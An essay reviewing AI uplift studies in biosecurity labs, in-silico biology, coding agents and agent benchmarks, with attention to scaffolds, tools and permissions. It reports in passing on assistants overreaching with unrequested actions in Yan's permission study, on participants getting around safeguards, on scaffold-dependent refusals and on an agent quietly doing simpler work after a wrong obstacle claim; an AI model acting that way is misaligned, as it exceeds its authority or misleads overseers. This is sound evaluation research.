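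In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research organization RAND published a closer look at this step, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026). The paper reconstructs what participants did from their conversations with the models, their laboratory notebooks and the study's records. Of the 77 people in the AI arm, 60 requested materials. According to the original scoring, 56 of those 60 requested the right ones, but only 12 went on to succeed. By that scoring, most people knew what to do but failed to carry it out in the lab.

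The notebooks showed that many participants had requested the right pieces of DNA along with others, and had then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues rescored everyone by what they used in their last attempt. Of the 60, 27 used a combination that couldn't work, and four more had the right pieces but the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who had a workable plan, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41% instead of the 21% that the original scoring implied.

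Of the 65 people in the AI arm who didn't complete the task, 17 never requested materials, 31 worked from a plan that couldn't succeed, and 17 failed with a workable plan. Bad plans were the most common obstacle, though we don't know how many of those 31 people would have failed at the bench even with a workable plan. People who chose correctly may have been more careful in general, in which case 41% is too high an estimate for everyone else.

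Tool access could affect these errors because choosing the pieces largely means comparing long strings of letters. Ordinary software does this exactly, but a language model that only reads the strings as text can easily make mistakes. A model that can run code could write a short program to compare the strings, then test and correct its suggestion before the participant entered the laboratory. In the previous section's worked example, code execution added 32 points to the success rate when the scaffold made good use of it, and a real effect of that kind would be plausible for this task. Hong and colleagues add that newer AI systems built for biology make far fewer errors in sequence analysis.

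The reanalysis can't show whether code execution would have helped, because nobody assigned it to some participants and withheld it from others. A wrong plan in a notebook could have several causes. The model may have had no way to run code, or had one and not used it. The participant may not have given the model the sequences, or may have misapplied good advice. Transcripts can help distinguish these causes, but even a transcript in which the model misreads a sequence doesn't show what the same model would have done with a tool. The published breakdown also covers only the AI arm, so it doesn't show whether people without AI made the same mistakes less often.

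Rodriguez and colleagues also compared models from mid-2025 with models from 2026 on the same subtask. The newer models gave more accurate advice, no longer made several of the serious mistakes, and handled badly written prompts much better. This is good evidence that the errors were not inherent in the task and that a model can avoid them without an expert user. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a future trial with more advanced models could find greater uplift.

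It is hard to say how much greater from a test of advice. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have finished, doubling the arm's success rate on this task from 16% to 32%. But this assumes that novices follow correct advice and that the 29 people with workable plans were typical. A participant who got a better first answer would also have asked a different second question, which no recording contains.

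A comparison between older and newer models can also mix two changes, because newer models often come with newer tools. If the 2026 model can run code and the 2025 model can't, the improvement reflects the combined effect of the model and the tool. To separate their effects, an evaluator would have to run both models with and without the tool. This test could show, without new participants, whether tool access could have mattered in the laboratory trial.

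### Biology tasks done entirely on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects with models from the same period. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, led the study. It gave 57 novices questions and problems from eight biology-related benchmarks. Ten participants without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program in Python. Each typically did one long task, with or without AI, and the longest task allowed 13 hours.

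AI access multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about four (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Adjusted accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it. The AI group scored higher on seven of the eight benchmarks. On one test of practical knowledge about working with human pathogens, novices scored 41% with AI and 10% without it.

Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. This comparison somewhat favors the novices, because they had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had 15 to 30. This difference in time doesn't affect the comparison between the two groups of novices.

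The exception among the eight benchmarks was a long virology task, on which the AI group scored 53% and the control group 58%. Both groups had received the main scientific paper on the subject. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this turned a search problem, where AI might have helped a lot, into a reading exercise. Giving the control group better materials can thus change an uplift study's result even when the AI tools stay the same.

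As far as the published methods show, participants had no agent, although two of the benchmarks are labelled "agentic", meaning that their tasks suit one. Participants had a chat tool connected to several models and a separate Deep Research mode, in which a model searches the web and writes a long report. They could use Deep Research once an hour, and did so on 37.5% of tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe no system that ran code for participants.

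The chat tool was still enough for a large gain on one of the three coding tasks, where people with AI scored 78% and people without it scored 17%, although only about 15 people attempted each task. On another, nobody in either group scored any points. These participants could program, so they could do by hand much of what a scaffold would do. The same chat tool might have been far less helpful to people who had never programmed. If so, the effect of code execution depends on the user's skill, and a study of programmers will tend to understate how much it helps people who can't program.

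Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, a wider test of research skills, the figures were 60% and 42%. Having more tools can't explain the models' higher scores on the question-and-answer tests, because the evaluators gave each model the question in a single prompt, without a conversation or any worked examples. The novices had models of similar quality, plus the internet and more time.

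Part of the explanation seems to be that people didn't know when to trust the models. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher, and that about half expressed uncertainty when models disagreed. A novice who checks an answer but can't tell whether it is right may discard a correct one. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the result was reversed, with novices using AI scoring 28% and the best model alone scoring 21%.

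On the long virology task, the models working alone had web access and tools, which the human participants' chat tool may have lacked. The models also had to find the main paper themselves. Two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts and received zeros, which lowered the average for models alone. Any comparison between people with AI and AI alone on this task therefore also reflects differences in tools, reading material and exposure to refusals.

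Zhang and colleagues report that about 90% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting around safeguards. The figure comes from a language model's reading of participants' written comments, so it may include people who met a refusal but didn't write about it. It still suggests that the ordinary safeguards of mid-2025 did little to reduce the measured uplift, at least on these questions.

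### Problems with interfaces

Giving people a feature does not guarantee that it will help them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a culture or an unfamiliar machine might have been the quickest way to ask for help. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in text. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it came to think it would have helped them more.

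*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research center, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. The researchers first tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video, voice and text, because they expected beginners to prefer seeing and hearing instructions. The participants found it distracting and mostly went back to the text. The system also repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

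For the main experiment, the researchers switched to OpenAI's o1 model with its deep research mode, which participants used through a plain text terminal. The red buttons disappeared, but participants complained that the answers were so long and detailed that reading them slowed the work. Since the model, its research mode and the interface all changed together, we can't tell which change solved the earlier problem. The episode still illustrates how a team can make an AI less useful by choosing an interface that seems richer.

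On their first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the experiment, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this favorable to it would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. One more person in each group succeeded on a second attempt, after advice from an expert. The published total for the control group after both attempts is three, but these counts add up to two. Because of the expert's advice, the totals after both attempts don't measure what either group could do without expert help.

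The two laboratory studies had opposite problems with task difficulty. The Los Alamos researchers judged their task too easy because people without AI could mostly complete it, and they recommend a task that almost nobody in the control arm can finish. In the Active Site trial, few people in either arm finished the core sequence. A task that is too hard for both arms hides the effect of AI, just as one that is too easy does. Intermediate measurements help in either case, and in the Active Site trial they provided most of the evidence that AI was useful.

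### Whether the blocked tools made the trial unrealistic

Critics of the laboratory trial argue that its low success rates are weak evidence about real threats, because nobody with bad intentions would work under its rules. The trial barred participants from posting questions on forums, emailing scientists under a cover story, working at night, and downloading a model with public weights to retrain it for biology.

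The objection combines two kinds of limit that have different effects. One applied to both arms, where participants could not use forums, email or messaging. This probably lowered success in both arms, but its effect on the difference between them is unclear. Blocking forums makes AI look more valuable than it would be in ordinary life if forum users can answer the same questions as a model, but less valuable if people need AI to help them write a good question to post.

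The limits on email and chat seem to have kept the internet arm, which served as the control, largely free of AI. Without them, a participant in that arm could have asked a friend, who could have asked a chatbot. Participants could also have passed advice from one arm to the other, which would break the assumption that one person's result doesn't depend on what others receive. In a survey, 65 of the 76 people in the internet arm said they had never used AI during the study, four said they had used it once or occasionally, and seven gave no answer. Excluding the four who reported using AI didn't change any of the conclusions.

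An alternative design would let both arms use every realistic resource, including help from other people, and withhold only AI from the control arm. This would still isolate AI's contribution, and the comparison would be more realistic. But it would be much harder to enforce, and results would vary more because some participants know more people who can help. Only nine people in the whole trial completed the core sequence, so extra variation would have made any effect of AI harder to detect. For a first large trial, blocking human help seems to have been the right choice.

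The limits that applied only to the AI arm matter more for estimating what AI could do. Hong and colleagues excluded other vendors' products to keep the strength of the treatment similar across participants. This is sensible if the purpose is to estimate the effect of a known set of models, but it means the trial provides no evidence about specialist biology agents, retrained models or custom scaffolds. Lifting these limits would be unlikely to help the control arm and could well increase the measured uplift. If the permitted chat products also lacked code execution, that would be another such limit, and readers could not take it into account.

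### Competing explanations of the low uplift

The trial had too little statistical power to settle the matter, but that doesn't explain why so few people succeeded. The researchers planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core sequence. By the formula in the previous section, detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people per arm.

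The trial was still large enough to rule out the 15-point gain that the forecasters expected. The 95% confidence interval for the difference on the core sequence runs from 9.9 points in favor of the internet arm to 6.9 points in favor of the AI arm. It is therefore fair to say that AI made little difference to how many people finished. The ratio between the arms is much less certain, and the data can't exclude a doubling from a very low base, so the trial doesn't show that AI fails to improve a novice's chances.

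Lack of hands-on skill was an obstacle. Seventeen people in the AI arm had a workable plan but failed to assemble the DNA, and participants valued videos more than chatbots. But the results suggest that AI can help with physical work. Experts had expected cell culture to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, yet it had the highest success rate of the main tasks and showed the clearest benefit from AI. In DNA assembly, more people failed because of a bad plan than because of bad laboratory work.

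The evidence that the models were too weak is strongest for that planning step, where newer models do better. Other research suggests that such weaknesses often disappear quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classified 44% of the findings as expired, meaning at most a fifth of the original effect remained, and another 34% as weakened. Most of the expired findings were failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or losing a fact in a long document, which resemble the sequence errors in the laboratory trial. But they tested only models, and findings about people who use models might last longer because people don't improve at the same rate.

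The Scale AI participants used many of the same models as the laboratory participants and did several times better than their controls, so the models of mid-2025 were not too weak to help novices in general. Something more specific held back the laboratory participants, such as errors on particular steps, the physical work, or the way they used the models.

Poor prompting probably also played a part. In an account published by METR (2026), one of the trial's co-authors argues that trials like this one measure a combination of what the model can do and how well people can use it. Many participants may learn slowly, and other developers may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. In either case, a trial held soon after a model's release would understate its later effect.

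The trial's data give only limited support to the prompting explanation. People who used the models more or uploaded more images were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. This could mean that better use wouldn't have helped, but people who are stuck also ask more questions, which would hide a benefit. The trial did not assign participants to different amounts of AI use or training. Hong and colleagues suggest more frequent training in future trials, and a trial that randomized training frequency could measure its effect directly.

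The effects of prompting and model strength are also hard to separate, because the newer models in the reanalysis responded better to the poor prompts that the older ones handled badly. Vague questions may greatly reduce the help a novice gets from a weak model but barely reduce the help from a strong one. This is an interaction, in factorial-design terms, so there may be no fixed share of the low uplift to assign to each cause.

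Missing tools could have produced much the same failures as weak models or poor prompts. A model that can run code may get a sequence right where the same model without code gets it wrong, and an agent that asks for the relevant file may help a novice who forgot to supply it. In a trial with one AI arm, these explanations all predict the same low success rate. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million and notes that most of it was fixed, so giving the recruited participants another model would have been straightforward. Measuring what one tool adds is harder because it requires randomly assigning the tool to only some of the participants with AI.

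## Experiments that change the AI system people work with

A few experiments have given every participant an AI system and varied the system. Some compare whole products, which can show that the choice of system matters but not which part made the difference. Others change only the model, one function, or the rules about what an agent may do without asking. These narrower changes are easier to interpret, but the experiments that isolate a function or a permission rule used short tasks that need little specialist skill.

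### A coding assistant and a coding agent

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared two complete programming tools. GitHub Copilot suggests code as a person types, and it answers questions in a chat panel. OpenHands is an agent that can run commands, browse the web, and create and edit files. Three of the four authors have positions at All Hands AI, which develops OpenHands, so they had an interest in the result.

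The 20 participants were students who used Copilot at least once a week and had never used a coding agent. Three-quarters of them had at least three years of professional programming experience. Each person spent 40 minutes with each tool, in random order, on problems of the same type: collecting and analyzing data from the web, adding a feature to an existing program, or fixing a bug in one. The researchers chose problems that existing agents had failed to solve alone.

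| | Copilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Participant's choice of several in the chat panel | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Who runs the code and creates files | The participant | The agent |
| Where the work happens | The participant's own computer | A web application |
| Correct solutions | 25% | 60% |
| Participant's time per correct solution | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Same, including the agent's working time | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

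The 35-point difference in correct solutions is statistically significant but imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 64 points if we treat the two percentages as independent. Testing each person with both tools helped keep the study small. By the formula from the earlier worked example, separate groups would need about 27 people each to reliably detect a difference of this size.

The model wasn't the same in both conditions. With Copilot, participants could choose among GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, and a separate, lighter model supplied suggestions as they typed. Chen and colleagues allowed this because it matches how people use Copilot, and they considered the models about equally good. This is reasonable for studying what happens when a programmer switches products, but it is a problem for measuring what an agent's tools add to a given model, because some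 Copilot users may have picked a model that was worse at their problem.

Two observations suggest which of the agent's tools mattered. Participants solved the two data-analysis problems, which required collecting information from the web and then running a program on it, only when they had the agent. With Copilot, they also spent much of their time installing software before they could run anything. One participant estimated that this took about eight minutes, a fifth of the session. The agent installed software itself, so participants rarely had to write to it about installation. But giving the Copilot users a computer with everything installed would also have removed this obstacle, and might have reduced the 35-point difference. A third condition, OpenHands with its ability to run commands switched off, would have measured how much that tool contributed.

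The halving of effort also depends on how Chen and colleagues counted time. For Copilot, they counted all the time from start to finish, but for OpenHands they counted only the time people spent reading the agent's output and writing the next instruction. Including the agent's working time raises the OpenHands average to 27.9 minutes, slightly longer than with Copilot. The agent therefore reduced the time that needed people's attention but not the total time, and that reduction is valuable only if people have something else to do while waiting. The averages also include only correct solutions, which came from different mixes of people and problems in the two conditions.

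Most participants (55%) said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, although this could easily be due to chance. They tended to prefer staying with Copilot in the future, even though they had solved fewer problems with it. If a study of present use let people like these choose their own tool, many would probably choose the less effective one, and the study would measure less uplift than the best configuration could provide.

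### METR's developer trials

METR's first trial with programmers made a still broader comparison, between AI and no AI. In 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%.

This result attracted attention because most people expected AI to save time. When they could use AI, the developers mostly used versions of Claude Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. One objection was that the model didn't work well with this editor. If so, the trial measured the effect of a poorly matched scaffold, and the developers might have saved time with the same model in another tool. The trial couldn't test this objection because it didn't randomize the choice of tool.

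A reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, gives another reason not to generalize from the 19%. It assumes that the true effect varies between repeated trials as much as it does in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, a repeat could find anything from a 55% decrease in task time to a 193% increase, even with no further progress in AI. The reanalysis still estimates the probability of a slowdown at between 66% and 79%. METR's own interval is much narrower because it accounts for chance within one trial but not for differences between trials.

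METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. The returning developers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks AI had probably become more helpful by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

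The main difficulty was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because METR might forbid AI on those tasks. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take them 20 hours.

Holding back tasks in this way can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. Across all ten tasks, AI saves 20% of the developer's time. If the developer submits only the six, the study will find no saving. Random assignment can't correct this because the four tasks that AI speeds up never entered the experiment.

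METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the selection worse. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Others reported that the quality of their finished work differed between conditions, for instance in how much documentation they wrote, so the hours being compared didn't always produce equivalent work.

Task times were also hard to measure when developers ran several agents at once. Someone might give an agent a task at nine o'clock, work on something unrelated, and return at eleven to spend ten minutes checking the result. It isn't obvious whether that task took ten minutes or two hours. METR's developers reported their own times, and some found it hard to say how long such tasks had taken.

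Parallel work also breaks the design's assumption that the condition assigned to one task doesn't affect how long another takes. A developer who checks on an agent every few minutes while doing a task without AI will take longer to finish that task. A person supervising four agents also has a different configuration from a person supervising one, even if the software is identical. Limiting the number of agents would make the treatment easier to define, but the study would no longer measure ordinary use for people who normally run several.

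METR listed several possible changes. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade people to comply. Assigning each developer to AI or no AI for the whole study would stop them from choosing tasks based on their condition, but it would reduce statistical power and probably drive away more of the people who dislike working without AI. METR also considered surveys, records of ordinary use, tests of agents working alone, and experiments in which everyone does the same task.

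### Two models and one fixed task

In a pilot published in November 2026, METR gave all participants AI and the same task, which was to reduce the running time of a script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further). METR randomly assigned them to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work. The Fable 5 group reached the Opus 4.6 group's final result 1.8 times as fast. METR ran the pilot mainly to try out the method and published it as a research note, a format that gets less review than its full reports.

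This design avoids most of the problems in the follow-up trial. Nobody has to give up AI, and developers can't hold back tasks because the researchers choose them. Everyone's script also gets the same kind of score, so researchers don't have to compare the value of unrelated pieces of work. If the interface doesn't reveal the model's name, researchers could also keep participants from knowing which version they have, which is impossible when one group has no AI.

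The drawback is that the experiment doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with working without AI. Suppose that people without AI would need 16 hours to reach the target level. The older model doubles their speed, and the newer one makes them 3.6 times as fast. But if they would need only six hours, the older model slows them down and the newer one makes them about 1.4 times as fast. Both cases are consistent with a 1.8-fold difference between the models, but a safety evaluator needs to know which one applies.

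*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes linking a series of such comparisons by measuring how long a person takes with the current model and then with its successor, and repeating this for each generation. If people work 1.8 times as fast with one model as with its predecessor, and 1.5 times as fast again with the next, the total speedup is 2.7 times. Multiplying the speedups is valid only if the people and the task stay comparable. The post notes that people take on different tasks when they get a better model. A task that was hard enough for the first comparison may also be trivial by the third. Even a long series must include a comparison with no AI to measure uplift over unaided work.

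The size of the speed-up also depends on the target level of performance the researchers choose. On an optimization task, people often make large improvements early and small ones later. If the group with the older model made nearly all its progress in the first five of eight hours, the group with the newer model could match its final result three hours sooner with a script only slightly better than the older-model group had at five hours. The newer model could also save only a modest amount of time but lead to a much better final script. Curves that show performance at every hour are therefore more informative than a single ratio.

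Counting only active human time settles what to record when an agent works alone, but it leaves out the agent's unattended work. Two agents that each need an hour of attention would score the same even if one runs for two hours and the other for 20. This measure might be right for a company whose researchers are its scarcest resource, but it would be a poor one for a user with a deadline or a limited token budget.

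Any difference in the scaffold, tools or token budget between the two groups would be part of the 1.8. Even an identical scaffold may suit one model better, since engineers usually adjust a scaffold to the model they have at the time. A researcher can still use the same scaffold for both models, which measures the effect of changing the model inside an unchanged product. The other option is to give each model the scaffold that suits it best. This measures the effect of changing the model and the product together, which is closer to what users experience when a company releases a new version.

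Evidence from ordinary work suggests a much smaller effect. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026) describes a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard. On June 12, 2026, a US export-control order abruptly shut off Fable 5, and for about two and a half weeks its users mostly had Claude Opus 4.8. Projects accepted their work at barely changed rates.

This doesn't contradict METR's pilot. Opus 4.8 is newer than the Opus 4.6 that METR tested, so the difference between the models was probably smaller than in the pilot. Someone also has to review each change before a project accepts it, and a better model may not speed up that review. Developers may also have chosen easier work while the stronger model was unavailable. Hua found that starting to use a coding agent raised the amount of accepted work far more than having a better model did. This agrees with the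 large difference between Copilot and OpenHands, but nobody randomly assigned developers to use agents, and those who adopted them may have been about to produce more anyway.

### One function switched on or off

Tang and colleagues made a much narrower change. They varied whether the agent could ask the person for information, a judgment or permission. In the system without this function, the person led the work and used the AI as a helper. Both systems ran on GPT-4o. Sixteen people planned trips with both systems, and another 16 wrote story outlines with both. Each attempt lasted 15 minutes.

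In travel planning, participants had to meet a budget and other constraints, and the researchers checked their plans automatically. Accuracy was 86.7% when the agent could call on the person and 72.7% when it couldn't. A language model scored the stories, giving an average of 68.4 to those written with the agent that could call on the person and 58.6 to the others. Twenty human raters who compared the stories in pairs also preferred those written with the agent that could call on the person. Participants reported less mental effort with that agent when writing stories, but the difference in travel planning could have been due to chance.

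Since the model and the ordinary tools were the same, neither can explain these gains. But the function that Tang and colleagues switched on gave the agent both a profile of each participant and rules about when to involve them and how to talk to them. The profile came from a questionnaire that participants filled in before the study about their knowledge, their preferences and the decisions they wanted to make themselves. The communication rules called for encouragement, casual language and step-by-step guidance. An agent that knows a traveler's preferences from the start could write a better plan even if it never asked a question. Separating these explanations would require testing further versions with only the profile or only the style of conversation.

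So an experiment can change one setting in the software and still change several things for the user. Similarly, in a study that turns on code execution, the agent could correct its errors, but it would also take longer to reply, show the user more technical output and perhaps ask for more approvals. The total effect of turning the setting on is still well defined, but it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to the agent's ability to correct its errors.

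Tang and colleagues published only statistically significant results, apart from mentioning the one on travel planning effort, so the overall pattern may look more consistent than it was. The tasks also suited an agent that asks questions, because only the traveler knows whether they would rather save money or be comfortable. A novice in a laboratory has fewer useful preferences to contribute, but only they can see what is on the bench. Many people in the Active Site trial's AI arm never uploaded an image, and an agent that asked for one might have changed that. Researchers could test this guess by changing one function while keeping the model the same.

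### Who approves the agent's actions

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, varied only the permission arrangements. The 113 participants, US residents who didn't work in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed the same 18 actions, described in the same way, to everyone. Eleven were necessary for its tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

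One group had to approve or refuse every action. For the second group, a model decided in advance which actions could run automatically and which needed the person's approval. The third group wrote its own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Arrangement | Unrequested actions blocked | Approval prompts per person | Total time spent on permissions |
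|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automatic review | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules written by the user | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. Their adjusted blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who had to approve each action (95% interval 8 to 32 points). It was also 14.5 points lower than the rate for automatic review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but the time saved was small and uncertain after counting the time needed to write them.

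Permissive rules explain only a little of this. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about, compared with 40% in the group that had to approve every action and 46% in the group with automatic review. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the users' rules. Writing the rules may have made people feel that the risky part was over, but Yan didn't test this. The approval rates also aren't directly comparable, because each participant's rules in this group determined which actions they were asked about.

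In the group with automatic review, Claude Sonnet 5 allowed eight actions and passed ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. A person therefore decided about every unrequested action in both this group and the group that approved each action, so the results don't show what happens when a model makes all the decisions. The main difference between the groups was that participants with automatic review saw eight fewer prompts about harmless actions. Removing those prompts didn't lead to more blocking, though one might expect it to if people approve carelessly because they see too many requests. But 18 prompts in a session of about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone, and a coding agent can take hundreds of steps.

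Toward the end of recruitment, Yan stopped assigning participants at random and put all new ones in the group that wrote rules, to bring its size closer to the others. These people might have differed from those who joined earlier, although all of them took part within two days. Writing rules changed both when people thought about permission and how many prompts they saw, and the study doesn't separate the two because it compares the three arrangements as wholes.

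The study measured protection from unwanted actions rather than uplift. The assistant followed a script and never failed at anything it had permission to do, so participants only had to let it proceed. They completed 94% of the necessary actions when they approved each one and 97% with automatic review, which leaves almost no room for an effect on performance. To measure how permissions change uplift, researchers would have to randomize permissions on a task where the agent makes real mistakes, then grade the work. Yan's results are a reason to also check which actions people approve.

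### How little of this evidence comes from novices

None of these experiments randomizes the scaffold or the tools for novices doing a skilled task, which would be the most direct test of how configuration changes novice uplift. The programmers had years of experience. Yan's participants had no software background, but their task didn't require one. Tang and colleagues used travel plans and stories as tasks, which most adults can attempt without training.

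*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) studied one student, who was also one of its two authors, over almost a year. She had taken a single university course on security and had never entered a hacking competition, but she had about six years of experience operating and engineering computer systems. That put her well ahead of a novice who has never used a command line.

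The student used an open-source scaffold called Cybersecurity AI, mostly with two Claude models from 2024 and early 2025. After practicing on other exercises, she attempted five from an earlier Austrian national competition and solved four. Schachner and Wachter compared her with people who had tried the same exercises and answered an online survey. The survey had 29 respondents, but for each exercise only 4 to 18 of them reported whether they had solved it.

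She solved one exercise in an hour, compared with an average of about 2.3 hours for the respondents, but needed seven hours for another that took them 1.8. On the slower one, the scaffold couldn't operate one of its tools correctly, so she had to do part of the work by hand. She spent ten hours and 20 attempts on the exercise she failed to solve, which only one of the four respondents who reported on it had solved. She usually tried more approaches than the respondents did and spent less time than average on each.

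The study has no control arm, and the survey respondents don't substitute for one. They reported their times from memory, and people who volunteer for a survey about a competition may be unusually good at it. Many had also used AI in their security work, so the comparison isn't between AI and no AI. Schachner and Wachter acknowledge most of these limits and didn't run statistical tests, which would have made little sense with one person.

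The student believed that the agent helped mainly by suggesting possible approaches and a sensible order in which to try them, which an ordinary chatbot can also do. The difficulty with the failed tool is a better clue to what the scaffold contributed, because it shows what happened when the student had to do a step that the agent normally performed. However, this is a single episode, and getting even a first impression of what the scaffold added would have required a second student using the same models in a plain chat window.

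## Tests of agents alone with tools and scaffolds changed

When agents are tested alone, researchers can try another scaffold by running the software again, without recruiting more novices. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on up to 300 tasks each, for more than 20,000 attempts in all. Excluding two models that ran on local machines, an attempt cost about 25 cents on average, and model fees totaled roughly $4,000. The Active Site trial, which tested one set of tools, cost $1.9 million.

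In the earlier worked example, a trial needed 556 people to detect an interaction between the scaffold and code execution. The same number of agent runs would cost about $140 at Harness-Bench prices. The runs would have to cover many different tasks, because 500 runs of one task provide information only about that task.

These tests are cheap because they have no human participants, but they therefore leave out the person who writes the instructions, decides whether to believe the result and may give up. That person can greatly affect the score. In the Scale AI study, novices using models often scored below the same models working alone.

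### The same science with and without code

An agent may fail a computer-based biology task because it lacks the biological knowledge or because it cannot write and run the required program. *Same Biology, Different Scores* introduces DISSECT, a benchmark of nine biosecurity tasks designed to distinguish these explanations. It includes two pairs of tasks in which both tasks have the same scientific content but only one requires code.

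Some models scored near the top on the version without code and near the bottom on the version with it. The ranking of the models could also reverse. This evidence is preliminary, as the paper acknowledges, because there were only two pairs and one awkward coding task could cause such a drop. If the result holds up, a single score for "biology ability" combines at least two abilities that don't rise and fall together.

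DISSECT changes what the task demands, while a tool ablation changes only which tools the agent may use. A model whose score drops sharply on the coding version may still explain the science correctly, which would be more helpful to a user who can program than to one who can't.

Code tools also made performance worse on some tasks that depended mostly on reasoning. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports similarly mixed results on SciCode, a set of 65 scientific programming problems. It compared two scaffolds, one that only prompts the model and one that also lets it run Python and search Wikipedia. With the tools, OpenAI's o3 rose from 4.6% to 9.2%, while DeepSeek V3 fell from 3.1% to zero. That is three more problems solved for o3 and two fewer for DeepSeek V3, so the changes could easily be due to chance. The difference in cost was much clearer, as the o3 runs went from $6 to $111.

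Some refusals in the DISSECT tests also occurred only when the model had a tool interface. Permission to run code can therefore trigger a safeguard, and if the grader counts refusals as wrong answers, the tool will seem to make the model less capable. In a trial that randomizes code execution, the measured effect could likewise combine the help from running code with the harm from extra refusals, and researchers would need the transcripts to tell them apart.

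### Agents that operate specialist biology software

In the RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could use biological research programs, many of which are hard to use without training. They asked seven models which program suits a task. Many scored around 80% when the question simply described a function, but many scores fell to between 30% and 70% when it described a research goal. The two sets contained different questions, so harder material may explain some of the drop.

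The agents then had to operate two of these programs, with ten attempts under each condition. Most ran in a ReAct scaffold, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. They could run commands and Python code, edit text and search the web. For one of the two programs, Lee and colleagues also ran some of the models in Cursor CLI, a commercial coding agent with its own tools.

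The scaffolds differed most clearly in refusals. When the task involved a harmless protein, all the refusals came from Claude Opus 4.7 in Cursor, and the same model never refused in the ReAct scaffold. Cursor differs from ReAct in both its instructions and its tools, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the refusals. But an evaluator who tested Opus 4.7 only in Cursor would have missed that the model didn't refuse the same work in ReAct.

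Lee and colleagues wrote three or four versions of each request to represent users with different amounts of knowledge. The shortest gave only the task and the minimum information, and the longer ones added hints and then biological details. The longer versions didn't reliably help, apparently because the added details rarely addressed the agents' mistakes. Many failures came from handling data or operating the software, which knowing more biology doesn't prevent.

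The exceptions support this explanation. With the harmless protein, agents often produced a result of the wrong length, and stating the correct length in the prompt mostly fixed this. With a viral protein, the most common mistake was to rely on one data file when the task also needed a second source. Agents made this mistake more often as the prompts became more detailed. Lee and colleagues suspect that the added details drew the agents' attention to the one file they relied on.

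A user's expertise can still matter, because a knowledgeable user can see the agent go wrong and correct it, while a written prompt is fixed before the agent starts. For example, Grok 4.3 often did something simpler after concluding that one of the programs couldn't run on the computer provided, a mistake that a user could have corrected in one sentence even though the written instructions, which said the program could run, had not prevented it.

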